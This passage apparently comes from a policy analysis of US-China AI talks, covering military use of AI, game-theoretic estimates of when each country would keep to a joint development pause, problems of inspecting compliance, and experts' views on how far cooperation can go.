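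Both militaries have an interest in speed. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He thinks commanders under pressure would come to rely on AI unless there are clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans. The understanding is therefore most believable for nuclear weapons, which the 2024 statement already covered.

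### What stricter terms would need

The size of the American lead affects the two countries in opposite ways. The table uses Roussel's formulas, the same inputs as before, and a 15 percent risk from racing. Each column gives the cost of losing control, C, above which a country would keep to a joint pause.

| American lead | United States keeps the pause if C is above | China keeps the pause if C is above |
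|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 7 months | 0.13 | 1.39 |
| 12 months | any value | 1.76 |
| 18 months | any value | 2.07 |

If the lead is as large as Trump claims, China would need to fear losing control of AI much more, or get much larger concessions, to accept a deal. The obvious concessions are chips and technology, which Trump doesn't want to share. A smaller lead would make China easier to satisfy but would also give the United States less time to respond to a breakout.

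Perceived danger probably matters more than the lead, because it affects whether governments sign, how much inspection they will pay for and how much they would gain by cheating. Suppose both governments see a 2 percent chance of catastrophe if both pause, 5 percent if one advances and 10 percent if both race. With Gan's other inputs, inspectors need a 59 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, up from 32 percent in the baseline, but each country will pay only 0.84 for inspection, down from 1.5. A pause is then possible only if the response window is at least 29 months, but the follower needs only 12 months to catch up. These governments could agree only if monitoring cost less than about 42 percent of the baseline.

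Opinion could change quickly, especially after a serious accident. Trump spoke against "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen and announced joint guardrails a day or so later, although he said he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In the midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unrestricted data-centre growth. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause on advanced AI.

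Inspection is harder to agree on. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said in September. As Coe and Vaynman describe, inspectors who could confirm a limit might also learn how the leader stays ahead. Washington would be more likely to accept tools that reveal little, such as power meters outside a data centre. An agreement to test such a meter at one site in each country would be a useful early sign.

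Response time is getting worse. Trump wants more data centres built at home, which would leave more chips available for a breakout if the two countries later agreed to pause. He also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would rule out Plan A's proposal to put American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach.

### How much more the relationship allows

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that present relations allow. In his view, China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. He still expects the dialogue to help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

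McGuire is probably right about limits on development while both governments talk and act as they do now. His explanation is less convincing, because in Roussel's formulas, the further behind a follower is, the more fear it needs to keep to a pause. A wider American lead might therefore make China less willing to pause.

Some Chinese researchers think shared danger makes more cooperation possible. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two countries can cooperate in practical ways while competing. The center has published a more specific version of the argument, which identifies two dangers that would benefit neither country. Rivals could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and AI could help small groups misuse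 biology in ways once open only to state laboratories.

This reasoning also supports agreements that go beyond a hotline. A country gains little military advantage by letting terrorists use its models, so an agreement to test whether models could help someone make biological weapons, or to protect models from theft, might hold with modest checks. Companies would still have commercial reasons to skimp on testing and security, but neither government would get ahead of the other by letting them.

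The argument's weakness is that Washington doesn't describe the danger as shared. Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. A government that sees the danger in its rival's models has a reason to race. Bessent also said in May that he didn't think there would be AI talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, and he spoke of spreading American practices and values to the world. China may want something else from the talks. In 2024 it treated the AI dialogue partly as a way to steady relations in general, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, while the Americans focused on security risks.

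Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. By then they could name the officials who will staff the incident channel and publish the kinds of accident that would trigger a warning. Neither step would slow anyone's AI development or expose many secrets. If the governments can't manage even that, McGuire's estimate of what the relationship allows will look too optimistic.
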